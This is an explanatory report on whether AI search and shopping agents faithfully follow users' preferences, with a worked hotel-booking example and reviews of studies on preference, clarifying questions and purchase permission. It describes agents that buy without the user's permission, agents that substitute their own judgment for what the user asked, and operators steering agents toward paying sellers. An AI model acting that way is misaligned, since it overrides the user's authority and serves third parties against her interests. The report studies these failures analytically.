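# Faithful Representation of User Preferences by Search Agents

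## How a search agent comes to decide for its user

A search agent is an AI system that looks for options, compares them, and recommends one to its user or takes one on the user's behalf. People use such agents to find televisions, flights, hotels, insurance policies and information. An agent's choice is faithful if it follows from the user's preferences, stays within the permission the user has given, and does not depend on anything irrelevant to those preferences, such as a commission from a seller. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a particular choice is faithful, because the user may see only one option out of dozens or hundreds.

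So far, agents handle little of the world's shopping. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cited a Bain & Company analysis in which AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. AI developers and payment companies are preparing for agents to handle much more. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets an agent pay within limits the user sets. Consumers are more hesitant. Visa (2026) reported that 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them.

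### From a list of links to a delegated choice

For about thirty years, a person who wanted a hotel typed a few keywords into a search engine, read down a list of links, opened some of them and booked on another site. The list was also distorted, because hotels paid for prominent positions and people mostly looked at the links near the top. But users could still look at the alternatives, and they made the decision themselves.

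*The Evolution of Digital Search* (Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift now under way to search by agents. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent turns it into a series of actions and returns a single recommendation or a finished booking. Their example is a request for a hotel like last month's but closer to downtown, with price and convenience mattering more than room size. A ranked list still exists, and the user may be able to open it, but Rothschild and colleagues expect that most people will not, and write that "the choice set from search becomes hidden."

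Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, describes the same change in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) as a move from using tools to delegating outcomes. It also observed in March 2026 that the shopping agents consumers actually encountered were cautious. They searched, compared and started simple actions with the user's confirmation. But a user who is shown only one hotel and approves it knows no more about the others than a user whose agent books without asking.

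*Who Are We Recommending To?*, a position paper from Spotify (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), proposes that delegation works best when the user can state the preference in advance, a machine can check the outcome, and a mistake would do little harm. Reordering printer paper meets these conditions, but choosing a dress for a friend's wedding does not, since the shopper partly finds out what she wants by looking at dresses. Abdollahpouri and colleagues also consider routine travel well suited to delegation. That is right for price and distance, which a user can state exactly and check afterwards. It is less clearly right for a preference such as a quiet room, which nobody can verify until the first night.

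### The parties, and why the user needs a way to check

A search involves at least three parties besides the user and the agent. The operator is the company that builds or runs the agent and may earn money from the agent's choices. The platform is the marketplace or search service that ranks offers and displays them to the agent. Providers are the firms that make the offers, in this case the hotels.

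Rothschild and colleagues divide the roles in nearly the same way. Their "consumer agent" is the search agent, their "discovery layer" is the platform, and their "firms" are the providers. They also include service agents, which answer and negotiate for those firms; Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, had already described a market in which software represents both sides. They don't give the operator a separate role. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does, naming three "principals" whose wishes its model has to weigh, namely Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its technology, and the end users. The distinction matters because the operator can instruct the agent and the user usually cannot see those instructions.

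The central argument of Rothschild and colleagues is that delegating search to an agent removes the user's own checks, which must be replaced. When users searched for themselves, search engines and sellers competed for their attention, sometimes by underhand means, and users caught errors and tricks by inspecting the links. No one else had to be on the user's side. Measures such as click rates described afterwards how well a search engine had done, but the system would have worked without them. With an agent, delegation "cannot function at scale" unless people can observe and audit whether the agent's choices match its user's preferences, and unless those choices resist manipulation. This holds however accurately the agent infers what people want. Having users inspect every decision would not solve the problem, because delegating would then save them nothing. A well-aligned agent is also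 not enough by itself, since it can choose only among the options that the surrounding system brings to it.

This prediction is about markets that barely exist yet, and it may be too optimistic in assuming that people will stop delegating to agents they cannot verify. A user who never sees the rejected hotels is unlikely to discover that one of them was better, and Rothschild and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work in which recommendations that look good make people less inclined to explore. Users could therefore keep delegating to unfaithful agents and be worse off for it. If so, the case for outside checks is stronger than the paper suggests, because users' distrust will not put pressure on agents to be faithful.

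### What the agent is made of

A search agent is built around a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text and that writes new text in response to what it receives. By itself, the model can only write. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the person carries them out, opening the calendar and sending the email.

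A tool call gets around this. The model writes a structured request, say for hotels on certain dates below a certain price, and other software runs the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, a model with a web search tool reads the results, determines whether to search again, and repeats this until it has an answer or reaches a limit. The guide also explains that when developers write their own tool, the model receives a description of the tool and whatever the tool returns, but never its code. If the code leaves out certain hotels, the text the model reads may not show that they are missing.

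The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, and it is the operator's most direct way to influence the model. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude models, but Lawfare noted that other AI labs keep theirs private.

The Model Context Protocol is an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. With it, a hotel platform can build one connection that serves many different agents. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024. By July 2026, when the project released the current version, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

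### One request, from the wording to the report

Suppose someone travelling to a conference asks an agent for "a quiet hotel near the venue, under $200". Three hotels have rooms.

| Hotel | Price | Quiet (out of 10) | Time to the venue | Pays for placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 | 4 | 10 minutes | No |
| B | $170 | 8 | 15 minutes | No |
| C | $195 | 8 | 5 minutes | Yes |

All three are under the limit, but none is best on everything. A is the cheapest and the noisiest. B and C are equally quiet, so the choice between them depends on whether saving ten minutes of travel is worth $25.

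The agent first has to interpret the request. The price limit is fairly clear, though the user has not said whether it includes taxes. "Near" might mean five minutes away or twenty. "Quiet" might be a firm requirement or a mild wish, and quite possibly the user has not decided. Visa's shopping benchmark, published in November 2026, tests how models handle requests like this. Visa gave 22 models three attempts at each of 15 shopping tasks in which the customer left some needs unsaid. A run passed only if the model uncovered every requirement in conversation and then correctly bought or declined to buy. Across all the models, 57.2% of runs passed. The five models that uncovered the most requirements averaged 70.2%, and the five that uncovered the fewest averaged 44.4%, although that gap is partly built into the test, since uncovering the requirements was a condition of passing.

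An agent can misread a vague word by mistake, but an operator can also exploit the vagueness. If the system prompt defines "near" as within ten minutes, hotel B is excluded before the search begins and the noisy hotel is the only alternative left to C, even though the definition looks reasonable and doesn't mention C.

The agent then searches, often several times. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million requests that agents sent to an open research search service between June and December 2025. Over 90% of sessions with more than one query had ten steps or fewer, and 89% of the intervals between steps were shorter than a minute. In fact-finding sessions, the agents frequently repeated almost the same query. They asked for about eight documents at a time on average and seldom changed that number during a session. The service held fixed collections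 of web pages, not live shops, so the figures may not apply exactly to agents that shop. But if a hotel agent behaves the same way, whoever ranks the results has a good deal of power, because an offer in thirtieth place will probably never reach the model.

That power belongs mainly to the platform, which may also refuse the agent entry. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), retailers differ in how much access they give shopping agents, and Amazon blocks outside agents. Providers influence the agent more subtly, through the text they write. Ning and colleagues found that, on average, 54% of the new words in an agent's next query had appeared in material it retrieved earlier in the session. This overlap doesn't prove that the agent took the words from that material, but it suggests that what a hotel puts on its page can affect what the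 agent looks for next.

The agent drops most of the options that the search returns. If it treats quiet as a requirement, it drops A at this step. These decisions depend heavily on figures that the agent did not produce. The platform may have calculated the quiet score from guests' reviews, or the hotel may have supplied it. If C's listed price omits a $10 fee, the true price is $205 and the agent should have dropped C too, but only the hotel and perhaps the platform know that. This step also leaves very little record. Search companies have long used the links people click and ignore to work out what they found useful. Agents read results without clicking, as Ning and colleagues point out, so the search log records the agent's queries but not how it judged the results.

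B and C remain, and the choice between them depends on how much weight the agent gives to money and to time. Any of the other parties might influence that choice. The platform can list C first because C paid, the hotel can write a description that makes language models more likely to choose it, and the operator, if it takes a share of the booking, can instruct the agent to favour its partners. The CMA warns of this in *Agentic AI and consumers*, saying that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and that people may end up with products that earn more for someone else and suit them less. It also notes that faithful agents make mistakes. It is hard to tell from a single result whether an agent was unfaithful or mistaken. In Visa's test, models passed all three attempts at the same task only 34.2% of the time, so an odd choice may just be inconsistency.

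Once the agent has settled on C, it can put the choice to the user or book without asking. Under the current version of the Model Context Protocol, a tool can pause to request a confirmation or a missing detail and finish once the answer arrives. Whether the question reaches the user depends on how the operator has built the agent, and an operator that earns money on completed bookings has a reason to limit questions. Agents already tend to buy when they should hold back. In Visa's benchmark, 54% of failed runs ended in a purchase. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, since a model also failed if it bought well without finding out enough to justify the decision.

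The agent's last step is to write the report, which is the only part most users read. It writes: "I found you Hotel C. It is quiet, five minutes from the venue and within your budget." This is all true. An agent with no sponsor, working for someone who dislikes commuting, would have chosen the same hotel and could have sent the same message. To distinguish that agent from one influenced by payment, an observer would have to know how much ten minutes matter to this user and whether the agent would still have picked C if C had paid nothing.

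## What it means to represent a user's preference

A request such as "a quiet hotel near the venue, under $200" contains different kinds of statements, and an agent can respect some while getting others wrong. "Under $200" is an instruction, and the receipt will show whether the agent obeyed it. "Quiet" is a stated priority, meaning that the user has said what to consider but not how to judge it. The agent still needs a criterion for measuring quiet. Guests' average noise rating, the distance to the nearest main road, and whether the room faces a courtyard are all reasonable criteria, but they can rank the same hotels differently.

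A preference is the user's own ranking of the options, all things considered. For example, she would rather have hotel B at $170 than hotel C at $195. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preferences, which depend on the situation, from values such as frugality, which are fairly stable and underlie many preferences.

An interest is what is good for the user, whether or not she wants it. If she gives a talk at nine the next morning, a good night's sleep may be in her interest even if she would rather stay above a bar. People usually know their own interests best, which is why economists often treat getting what you want as a proxy for well-being. The proxy fails when the user has her facts wrong or when someone else has cultivated the want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that AI makes the second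 failure more likely, because the system that satisfies a preference may also have induced it.

### Turning a preference into numbers

The standard way to put a preference into numbers is a weighted sum. The agent scores each option on each thing the user cares about, multiplies every score by a weight for how much that thing matters, and adds up the results. For the hotels:

score = (weight of quiet × quiet) + (weight of closeness × closeness) + (weight of savings × savings)

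Quiet is already scored out of 10. Suppose the agent scores closeness as (20 − minutes to the venue) / 2 and savings as (200 − price) / 10, so a hotel scores 0 for closeness if it is twenty minutes away and 0 for savings if it costs $200. The weights add up to 1, and two travellers both give quiet a weight of 0.5. The thrifty one gives savings 0.4 and closeness 0.1, and the hurried one does the reverse.

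| Hotel | Quiet | Closeness | Savings | Total for the thrifty traveller | Total for the hurried traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| B | 8 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.45 | 5.3 |
| C | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 4.95 | 7.05 |

The agent should book B for the thrifty traveller and C for the hurried one. Both travellers could have typed the same request, and both hotels fit it, so the agent can't tell from the wording which to book.

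The weights also imply how much each traveller would pay to save a minute. One point of closeness is two minutes and one point of savings is ten dollars, so a minute is worth $1.25 under the thrifty weights and $20 under the hurried ones. The answer switches from B to C at $2.50 a minute, which is the $25 difference in price divided by the ten minutes saved. The hurried weights look extreme in these terms, since few people would pay $200 to save ten minutes, but a user who saw only "closeness 0.4, savings 0.1" would probably not notice that.

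A weight's meaning also depends on the scale it multiplies. If the agent scored savings in steps of twenty dollars instead of ten and kept the thrifty traveller's weights the same, B and C would tie at 4.85. An operator that wanted to favour C could therefore help it considerably without changing any weights.

A weighted sum also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. With weights of 0.3 for quiet, 0.2 for closeness and 0.5 for savings, the noisy hotel A beats B by 5.2 points to 4.4 because its low price outweighs the noise. A light sleeper would not accept the noise however low the price. If quiet is a firm requirement, the agent has to remove noisy hotels before it calculates the scores.

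A checklist represents requirements better. In *AgenticShop*, a test of shopping agents, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a checklist for each shopper from past purchases and reviews. The checklists cover brands, price, reviews, function, looks, and sellers and delivery, and each item is fairly easy to verify. But a list of requirements leaves out how much of one thing the shopper would give up for another. For example, B and C would both pass a checklist of quiet, near and under $200.

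If nobody supplies the weights, the agent's choices still imply some. Gebreegziabher and colleagues ran four web agents on 14 tasks, such as booking flights and renting cars, on copies of real websites. When the instructions mentioned no values or preferences, the agents leaned towards frugality and conformity. A default like that suits a thrifty traveller, but one who cares more about saving time would get the wrong hotel and wouldn't know that the agent had assumed a preference for her.

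### One priority, two criteria, opposite answers

In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) studied what agents do when a user names a priority but doesn't specify the criterion. They asked two web research agents, one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and one on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. One version of the prompt added a sentence asking for special attention to long-term growth potential, another added one for long-term business resilience, and a third named no priority. Each agent ran each version six times, for a total of 36 runs. Sharma labelled all the reports, and Suchdev labelled a sample, without seeing which agent or prompt had produced them.

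Of the 24 reports that had a priority to follow, 21 focused on it, and the other three gave growth and resilience equal attention. But the agents judged growth differently. In four of its growth reports, the OpenAI agent said which company had the stronger growth prospects, and it chose Microsoft each time because Microsoft's growth was less risky or more predictable. The Anthropic agent did so in two of its growth reports and chose Alphabet both times because Alphabet was growing faster. Neither reading is a mistake, since someone about to retire might well mean steady growth and someone with forty years to invest might mean fast growth. No agent asked which the user meant, and every run ended in a finished report.

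All nine reports that named a more resilient company named Microsoft. The OpenAI reports cited its lower dependence on advertising, which suffers in recessions, while the Anthropic reports cited its credit ratings. The two criteria agreed here, but they would give different answers for a company with excellent credit and a business that shrinks in every downturn. A user who had seen only the matching verdicts would not expect that difference.

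Someone reading the OpenAI agent's search log would have had trouble telling which priority the user had stated, let alone how the agent had interpreted it. Its runs shared 43% of their search words whether or not they had the same prompt. It cited nine documents under every version of the prompt, and these made up 94% of its citations. The Anthropic agent used different search words under different priorities, but the sources it cited did not differ detectably.

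This is a small study, with one comparison task, two agents, a single day and six runs of each prompt. The disagreement about growth rests on six reports, because the other six growth reports didn't clearly rank the companies on it. Two of the Anthropic agent's reports under other prompts add slightly to the evidence, since they also put Alphabet ahead on growth because of its pace. All eight growth rankings in the study therefore split by agent, which would happen about once in 35 tries if the verdicts were shuffled at random. The Anthropic agent used pace even when the prompt didn't ask about growth, so pace looks more like a default than an interpretation of the request. The agents also differed in tools and settings, so Sharma and Suchdev do not attribute the difference to the models. They didn't ask any users what they meant by growth, so it is unknown whether either agent judged it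 as a given user would have wanted.

### Users who have no settled preference

Letting users see and change the criteria, as Sharma and Suchdev suggest, assumes that users have a view to express. Psychologists have doubted this since around 1970. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment in which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people in a Las Vegas casino a pair of bets. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten chances in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the long shot higher, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet.

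If people simply looked up their preferences, both ways of asking should have found the same one. In a related experiment on weights, people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in whatever would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that choosing leads people to go by whatever matters most, while filling in a number makes them trade one thing against another. So an agent that asks the traveller to pick between hotels A and B may conclude that quiet matters a great deal to her. If it asks instead how much extra she would pay for a quieter room, it may conclude that she mostly wants a bargain.

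Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from research of this kind that merely asking about a preference changes it. They also review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak. This makes it harder to verify an agent's choices by asking users whether they are happy. A traveller who approved hotel C may say afterwards that it suited her perfectly, but she might have said the same about hotel B if she had approved it instead.

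The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the reversals and reproduced them instead, but two later teams eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Slovic himself limits the claim to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Someone who books a room near the same office every month has had a good deal of practice and feedback, unlike someone choosing health insurance. Even a traveller who can't decide between B and C may be certain that she doesn't want a noisy hotel at $400.

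Sometimes the user doesn't know enough to have a preference. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) built a model of such users called CoPref, which sorts a product's features by what a person needs before she can form a preference about them. She can state a preference about price when asked, but she may have to see examples of a sweater's cut, and she needs an explanation of the difference between two fabrics she has never heard of. Economists call these search, experience and credence features, respectively. Saracay and colleagues studied 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater, and none of them could say what they wanted on all ten features without help. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time when they asked for examples and 75% of the time when they asked for an explanation, though they might not have stated the same preference a week later.

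CoShop, a benchmark based on CoPref, tests agents on simulated shoppers who start with only a few preferences. The agent gets up to five turns of conversation, then searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, going only by the preferences she has formed so far. The run succeeds if she picks the target, an item that the real person behind the simulation had bought or rated highly. The best success rates were 56% on clothes, by GPT-5.2, 46% on films and 20% on books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received every preference at the start and 27.6% when it had to develop them in conversation, so searching was not the main difficulty. No agent brought out more than 54% of the shoppers' preferences on average, and the agents typically explained no technical features. Newer models have overtaken all five that Saracay and colleagues tested,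 and may do better on CoShop.

Saracay and colleagues also speak of users "constructing" preferences, but CoShop doesn't go as far as Slovic. Each simulated shopper has a target item, whose features determine the right answer to any question. Her preference exists from the start, and she only has to discover it. The people in the casino seem to have had no answer until somebody asked. When a user only lacks information, an agent can supply it, and there is then a fact about whether she ended up with what she wanted. A user who has no preference yet needs help making up her mind, and different kinds of help may lead her to different conclusions, each of which she could defend. Slovic and two colleagues compared people who give this kind of help to architects, as opposed to archaeologists who uncover what is already there. If the helper earns a commission on one of the options, the help may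 be biased toward it.

### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general AI assistant. They point out that a preference is only an ordering. It shows that the traveller ranks B above C but not why, and the agent needs the reason as soon as something changes. If she likes B because it is quiet, she will want to hear about the roadworks outside, but she may not care if she likes it because it is cheap.

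People form preferences from reasons and values, which can't always be measured on the same scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. A person might find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal. If they were equal, an extra dollar on either side would settle the choice, but here it would not. A weighted sum can't represent this, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger. Preferences can also change when a person learns something or gets used to having few options, and the rule "satisfy her preferences" doesn't specify which version the agent should satisfy.

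Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the agent instead meet the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what you want, and it helps you think about a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It also respects the values behind your requests and other people's values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that much of the objection does not apply to a hotel booking. They name travel planning and buying groceries as settings where people often know how to weigh time against comfort or quality against cost, so a single score can represent what they want. The traveller who hesitates between B and C is probably just unsure what ten minutes are worth to her. They also agree that a good assistant still has to learn what each user prefers. The disagreement is about agents with a wide remit. An agent that manages someone's purchases for years, picks her insurance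 and decides what she sees will meet choices that have no common scale, and it will help form the tastes it serves.

Standards for a role are harder to verify than a user's preferences. An operator has more room for excuses when the claim is "a good assistant would have recommended C" than when it is "this user values a minute at more than $2.50". For the narrow choices that search agents mostly make today, this is a reason to keep preferences as the target and use the standards of a good assistant as a guide when the preferences don't settle the choice.

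### How an accurate ranking can leave the user worse off

An assistant that knows exactly what its user wants and ranks every product correctly can still leave her worse off than having no assistant, if she makes the final choice herself. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, call this the alignment paradox. They derive it from a mathematical model of a market with three products of different quality. In the model, a consumer's true benefit from a product is what its quality is worth to her, minus the price. But when she compares two products herself, she gives too much weight to whichever of price and quality stands out, meaning whichever differs proportionally more between the two products.

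In an invented example, a shopper values each point of quality at $10, but when price stands out she counts only 60% of that, or $6. At first the shop shows her only a premium and a budget product. Then it adds an AI assistant that can also find a middle product sold elsewhere and shows her the two products best for her. The new competition lowers the shop's prices.

| Product | Quality | Price before | Price with the assistant | True benefit before | True benefit with the assistant |
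|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 10 | $50 | $48 | $50 | $52 |
| Middle | 8 | not on show | $34 | – | $46 |
| Budget | 4 | $16 | $15 | $24 | $25 |

Before a user has the assistant, she sees that the premium product has six more points of quality than the budget one and costs $34 more. The six points feel worth $36 to her, so she buys the premium product and gains $50. The assistant then shows her the premium product and a middle product, correctly ranked first and second. The premium product now has two more points than the middle product and costs $14 more. The two points feel worth $12, so she buys the middle product and gains $46. She is $4 worse off than before, even though the premium product is ranked first and has become cheaper.

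An agent choosing for her would have taken the premium product, so delegation avoids the paradox if prices stay the same. But prices may change, because an agent gives quality its full weight, which can let sellers of better products charge more. In the model, some consumers lose out in that way instead. The paradox is also about individual consumers. Consumers as a group gain from the assistant in the case the example follows, where the shop itself carries both the premium and budget products.

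Guo and colleagues offer a theory but no experiment. They assume that each consumer has a valuation of quality that doesn't depend on how she compares products, and that the assistant knows it. If Slovic is right, the shopper who switches to the middle product may be forming her preference rather than misjudging it, in which case her $4 loss exists only in the model. One way to find out would be to show her the calculation. If she switches back to the premium product, she had made a mistake, but if she understands the figures and still keeps the middle product, it is hard to argue that she preferred the premium one.

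### A working definition, and a misinformed user

The same test helps sharpen the definition of a faithful choice without assuming that every user has a complete set of weights. To follow from the user's preferences, a choice must rest on criteria and weights that she holds, or would accept as her own on seeing them. It must also stay within her permission, and the agent must be one that would have made the same choice if anything irrelevant to her preferences had been different. The search counts as part of the choice, because otherwise an operator could satisfy the definition by making sure the agent never found hotel B. The user's acceptance counts only if the agent won it with true and relevant information, since a persuasive agent could get a user to accept almost any weights.

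On this definition, B and C can both be faithful answers to the same request. But the agent may not choose the hurried weights on the grounds that C pays for placement, even if the traveller would have accepted those weights. Taken literally, the definition also forbids tossing a coin between two hotels she ranks equally, since the coin has nothing to do with her preferences either. That seems too strict, because a fair coin favours neither hotel. A commission favours the same hotel every time, and the agent will face many close calls when users' preferences are loosely formed.

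An agent can also meet the definition without making the user better off if she is misinformed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he is allergic to cherries. Similarly, suppose the hurried traveller choosing a hotel gives the agent the address of the convention centre, but the organisers have moved the conference to a university across town, five minutes from B and fifteen from C. Using the address she gave, the agent still scores C at 7.05 and B at 5.3. With the right address and the same weights, C would get 5.05 and B would get 7.3.

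Booking C would follow her instruction but not her preference, because she gave the address only to say that she wanted to be near the conference. B is the faithful choice if the agent could have known about the move. If it couldn't, booking C is still faithful but based on bad information, as when an agent books C at $195 without knowing about a hidden fee. An agent that knows about the move should normally tell her before booking anything, because she may have other reasons for staying near the convention centre.

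Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a more general version of this idea, in which the agent satisfies the preferences the user would have if she were better informed. This works well for facts such as addresses and allergies, but it becomes risky when the agent starts to correct other things. Suppose the traveller's past reviews suggest she sleeps soundly anywhere. The agent infers that a better-informed version of her wouldn't pay for quiet, and it books A. This might be in her interest, since she would save money and sleep just as well. But she asked for quiet, and the agent has replaced her weights with its own estimate of what they ought to be. It could have shown her the evidence and let her decide. If she had seen it and still wanted a quiet room, booking A would be unfaithful even if she slept well there.

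## When an agent should ask, and what it may do unasked

Showing the traveller the evidence and letting her decide interrupts her, and she delegated the search partly to avoid that. The agent may still have to interrupt her if it doesn't know what she wants or lacks her permission to act. Permission is what a user has allowed an agent to do without asking again. It is separate from preference, since a traveller can want a room without having authorised the agent to book it or to give the hotel her passport number.

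### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the traveller gives more weight to price or to location. From her past bookings, it estimates a probability of 0.6 for price and 0.4 for location.

| Hotel | Score if price-minded | Score if location-minded | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.78 |
| B | 5.45 | 5.3 | 5.39 |
| C | 4.95 | 7.05 | 5.79 |

If the agent can't ask, it should book C, even though the traveller is probably price-minded. Wrongly booking C would lower a price-minded traveller's score by half a point, whereas wrongly booking B would lower a location-minded traveller's by 1.75. If the agent asks and gets an accurate answer, it can book whichever hotel suits her, for an expected score of (0.6 × 5.45) + (0.4 × 7.05) = 6.09. This is 0.30 higher than the expected score for booking C without asking, so asking is worthwhile only if the interruption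 takes less than 0.30 off her score.

In money, the expected gain from asking is $7.50. Her answer changes the booking only if she is price-minded, which has a 60% chance. In that case she saves $25 and gives up ten minutes that are worth $12.50 to her, so she is $12.50 better off. Many people would answer a text message for $7.50, though perhaps not during a meeting.

The value of a question depends on how likely the answer is to change the booking and how much she would gain from the change. A simpler rule, to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below some level, therefore goes wrong even with three hotels. Suppose an interruption lowers the score by 0.30. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she is price-minded, asking would raise the expected score by only 0.25, so the agent should book C without asking. At 70% the gain is 0.35 and the agent should ask, although it is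 now surer of what she wants. The gain is highest at about 78%, where B and C have the same expected score, and by 90% it has fallen to 0.175.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that follows this reasoning. A language model estimates how likely each possible preference is, simulates the user's answers to several candidate questions, and works out how much each question would improve the final choice. The agent asks the question that would help most, and stops when no question would help enough to outweigh a fixed penalty for asking. They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and vague shopping requests. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. Agents that asked a fixed number of questions did better as that number rose, up to a point, and then did worse,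 because the penalty for the extra questions outweighed the benefit of the answers.

The method was less successful when the penalty for asking a question was high. In one game with the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty, which Dong and colleagues chose themselves. They regard measuring the real burden on a user as an open problem. An operator paid by hotel C could set the penalty high, since the agent books C if it doesn't ask.

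Sometimes the agent can find the answer in the user's records instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who oversees several agents and can answer only one question at a time. Each agent can search existing records, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the missing information. The paper proves that no rule that treats each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order, because one question may hold up a more urgent one. An agent with other work to do can also be better off asking early, since it can continue while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, the paper's method for coordinating the agents had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

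The model assumes that the person's answers are correct, which is a strong assumption about someone who hasn't made up her mind. It also doesn't address whether the agent may look through the records. Reading the traveller's email to find out how she feels about price would save her a question, but she may not have agreed to it.

### Why a good match does not authorise a purchase

According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no value as information if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. Asking the traveller about breakfast is pointless if all three hotels serve the same one. But even if the agent is certain that she would choose hotel C, it may still need to ask before paying for a non-refundable room, because her answer would change what it is authorised to do.

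A choice can also be permitted but unfaithful. If she has told the agent to book any room under $200, it has permission to book the noisy hotel A, but that choice is not faithful because she asked for quiet.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) examined when people would let an agent buy something without asking. Fifteen people judged 270 cases about buying clothes and booking hotels as if they were the customer. Each case described the customer's history, the product, the price compared with the customer's limit, the return policy and the availability. The judges chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. The researchers wrote the cases by starting from ones in which everything was favourable and usually changing one thing at a time, such as by making the sale final or removing the information about the feature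 the customer cared about.

Even when everything was favourable, the judges allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 judgments. They required confirmation in 33 and ruled out buying in four. They allowed automatic purchases in 50% of hotel cases but only 25% of clothing cases. They also disagreed a great deal, especially about price. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

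Shimizu and colleagues then gave the cases to sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want to hear from the agent unless it was truly necessary. When a judge had withheld permission for an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway between 39% and 87% of the time, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 42% and GPT-5.5 at 51%. These instructions push a model towards buying, so the rates would probably be lower with a neutral prompt. Under cautious instructions, the models overstepped much less but held back more often than the judges wanted.

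The models almost always kept to an explicit spending limit, buying in only 0.4% of cases when the price was above it. They gave much less weight to taste, buying 89% of the time when the card described the item as a poor match. In 60% of the purchases they made without good evidence about the feature the customer cared about, their own output had already marked that evidence as missing or conflicting.

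People draw the line in different places, so Shimizu and colleagues also tried to learn it for each judge. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a judge's decisions predicted with a median accuracy of 79% whether that judge would allow an automatic purchase in new cases. For the one judge who labelled every case, a model trained on decisions about clothes predicted decisions about hotels poorly, and vice versa. Permission to buy clothes is therefore weak evidence of permission to book a hotel.

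The researchers also turned each judge's decisions into a short list of rules and added the list to the models' instructions. Unauthorised purchases fell by 35 percentage points on average, but the share of permitted purchases that the models failed to make rose from 15% to 36%. Because the rules came from the same cases used to test the models, the experiment is a better test of whether models follow rules than of whether the rules would suit new purchases.

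A separate check worked without any personal data. Before each purchase, a second, cheaper model read the product information and determined whether it settled the customer's concern. The check stopped every purchase made on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instructions, this took 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had confirmed every purchase. The researchers wrote the test cases so that the evidence was clearly present, absent or contradictory, and real product pages are harder to assess. The fifteen judges were imagining someone else's purchases, and two were authors of the paper, although the main results held without those two.

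### Scoring success and burden separately

An agent can avoid overstepping by asking about everything, but then the user does most of the work. A fair test therefore has to count the burden on the user, meaning the questions that the task did not require. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) does this for agents that book and buy through a platform with its own interests. The results in the paper's first version no longer stand, because Liu rebuilt the environment and reran everything for the current version.

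The platform and the user are both programs that follow fixed scripts, so every case has a known right answer. In each of 192 situations, such as booking a hotel room or renting a car, the agent receives a request, a record of past preferences, 12 personal details and six options. The user's standing instructions require the agent to take the cheapest option that meets the requirements, stay within a budget and share only what the service needs. It must also ask before sharing two named details and, in some situations, before spending above a certain amount. Liu runs each situation once as a control and nine times with one thing changed, which makes 1,920 booking scenarios. The published results use the 1,510 that Liu reserved for testing.

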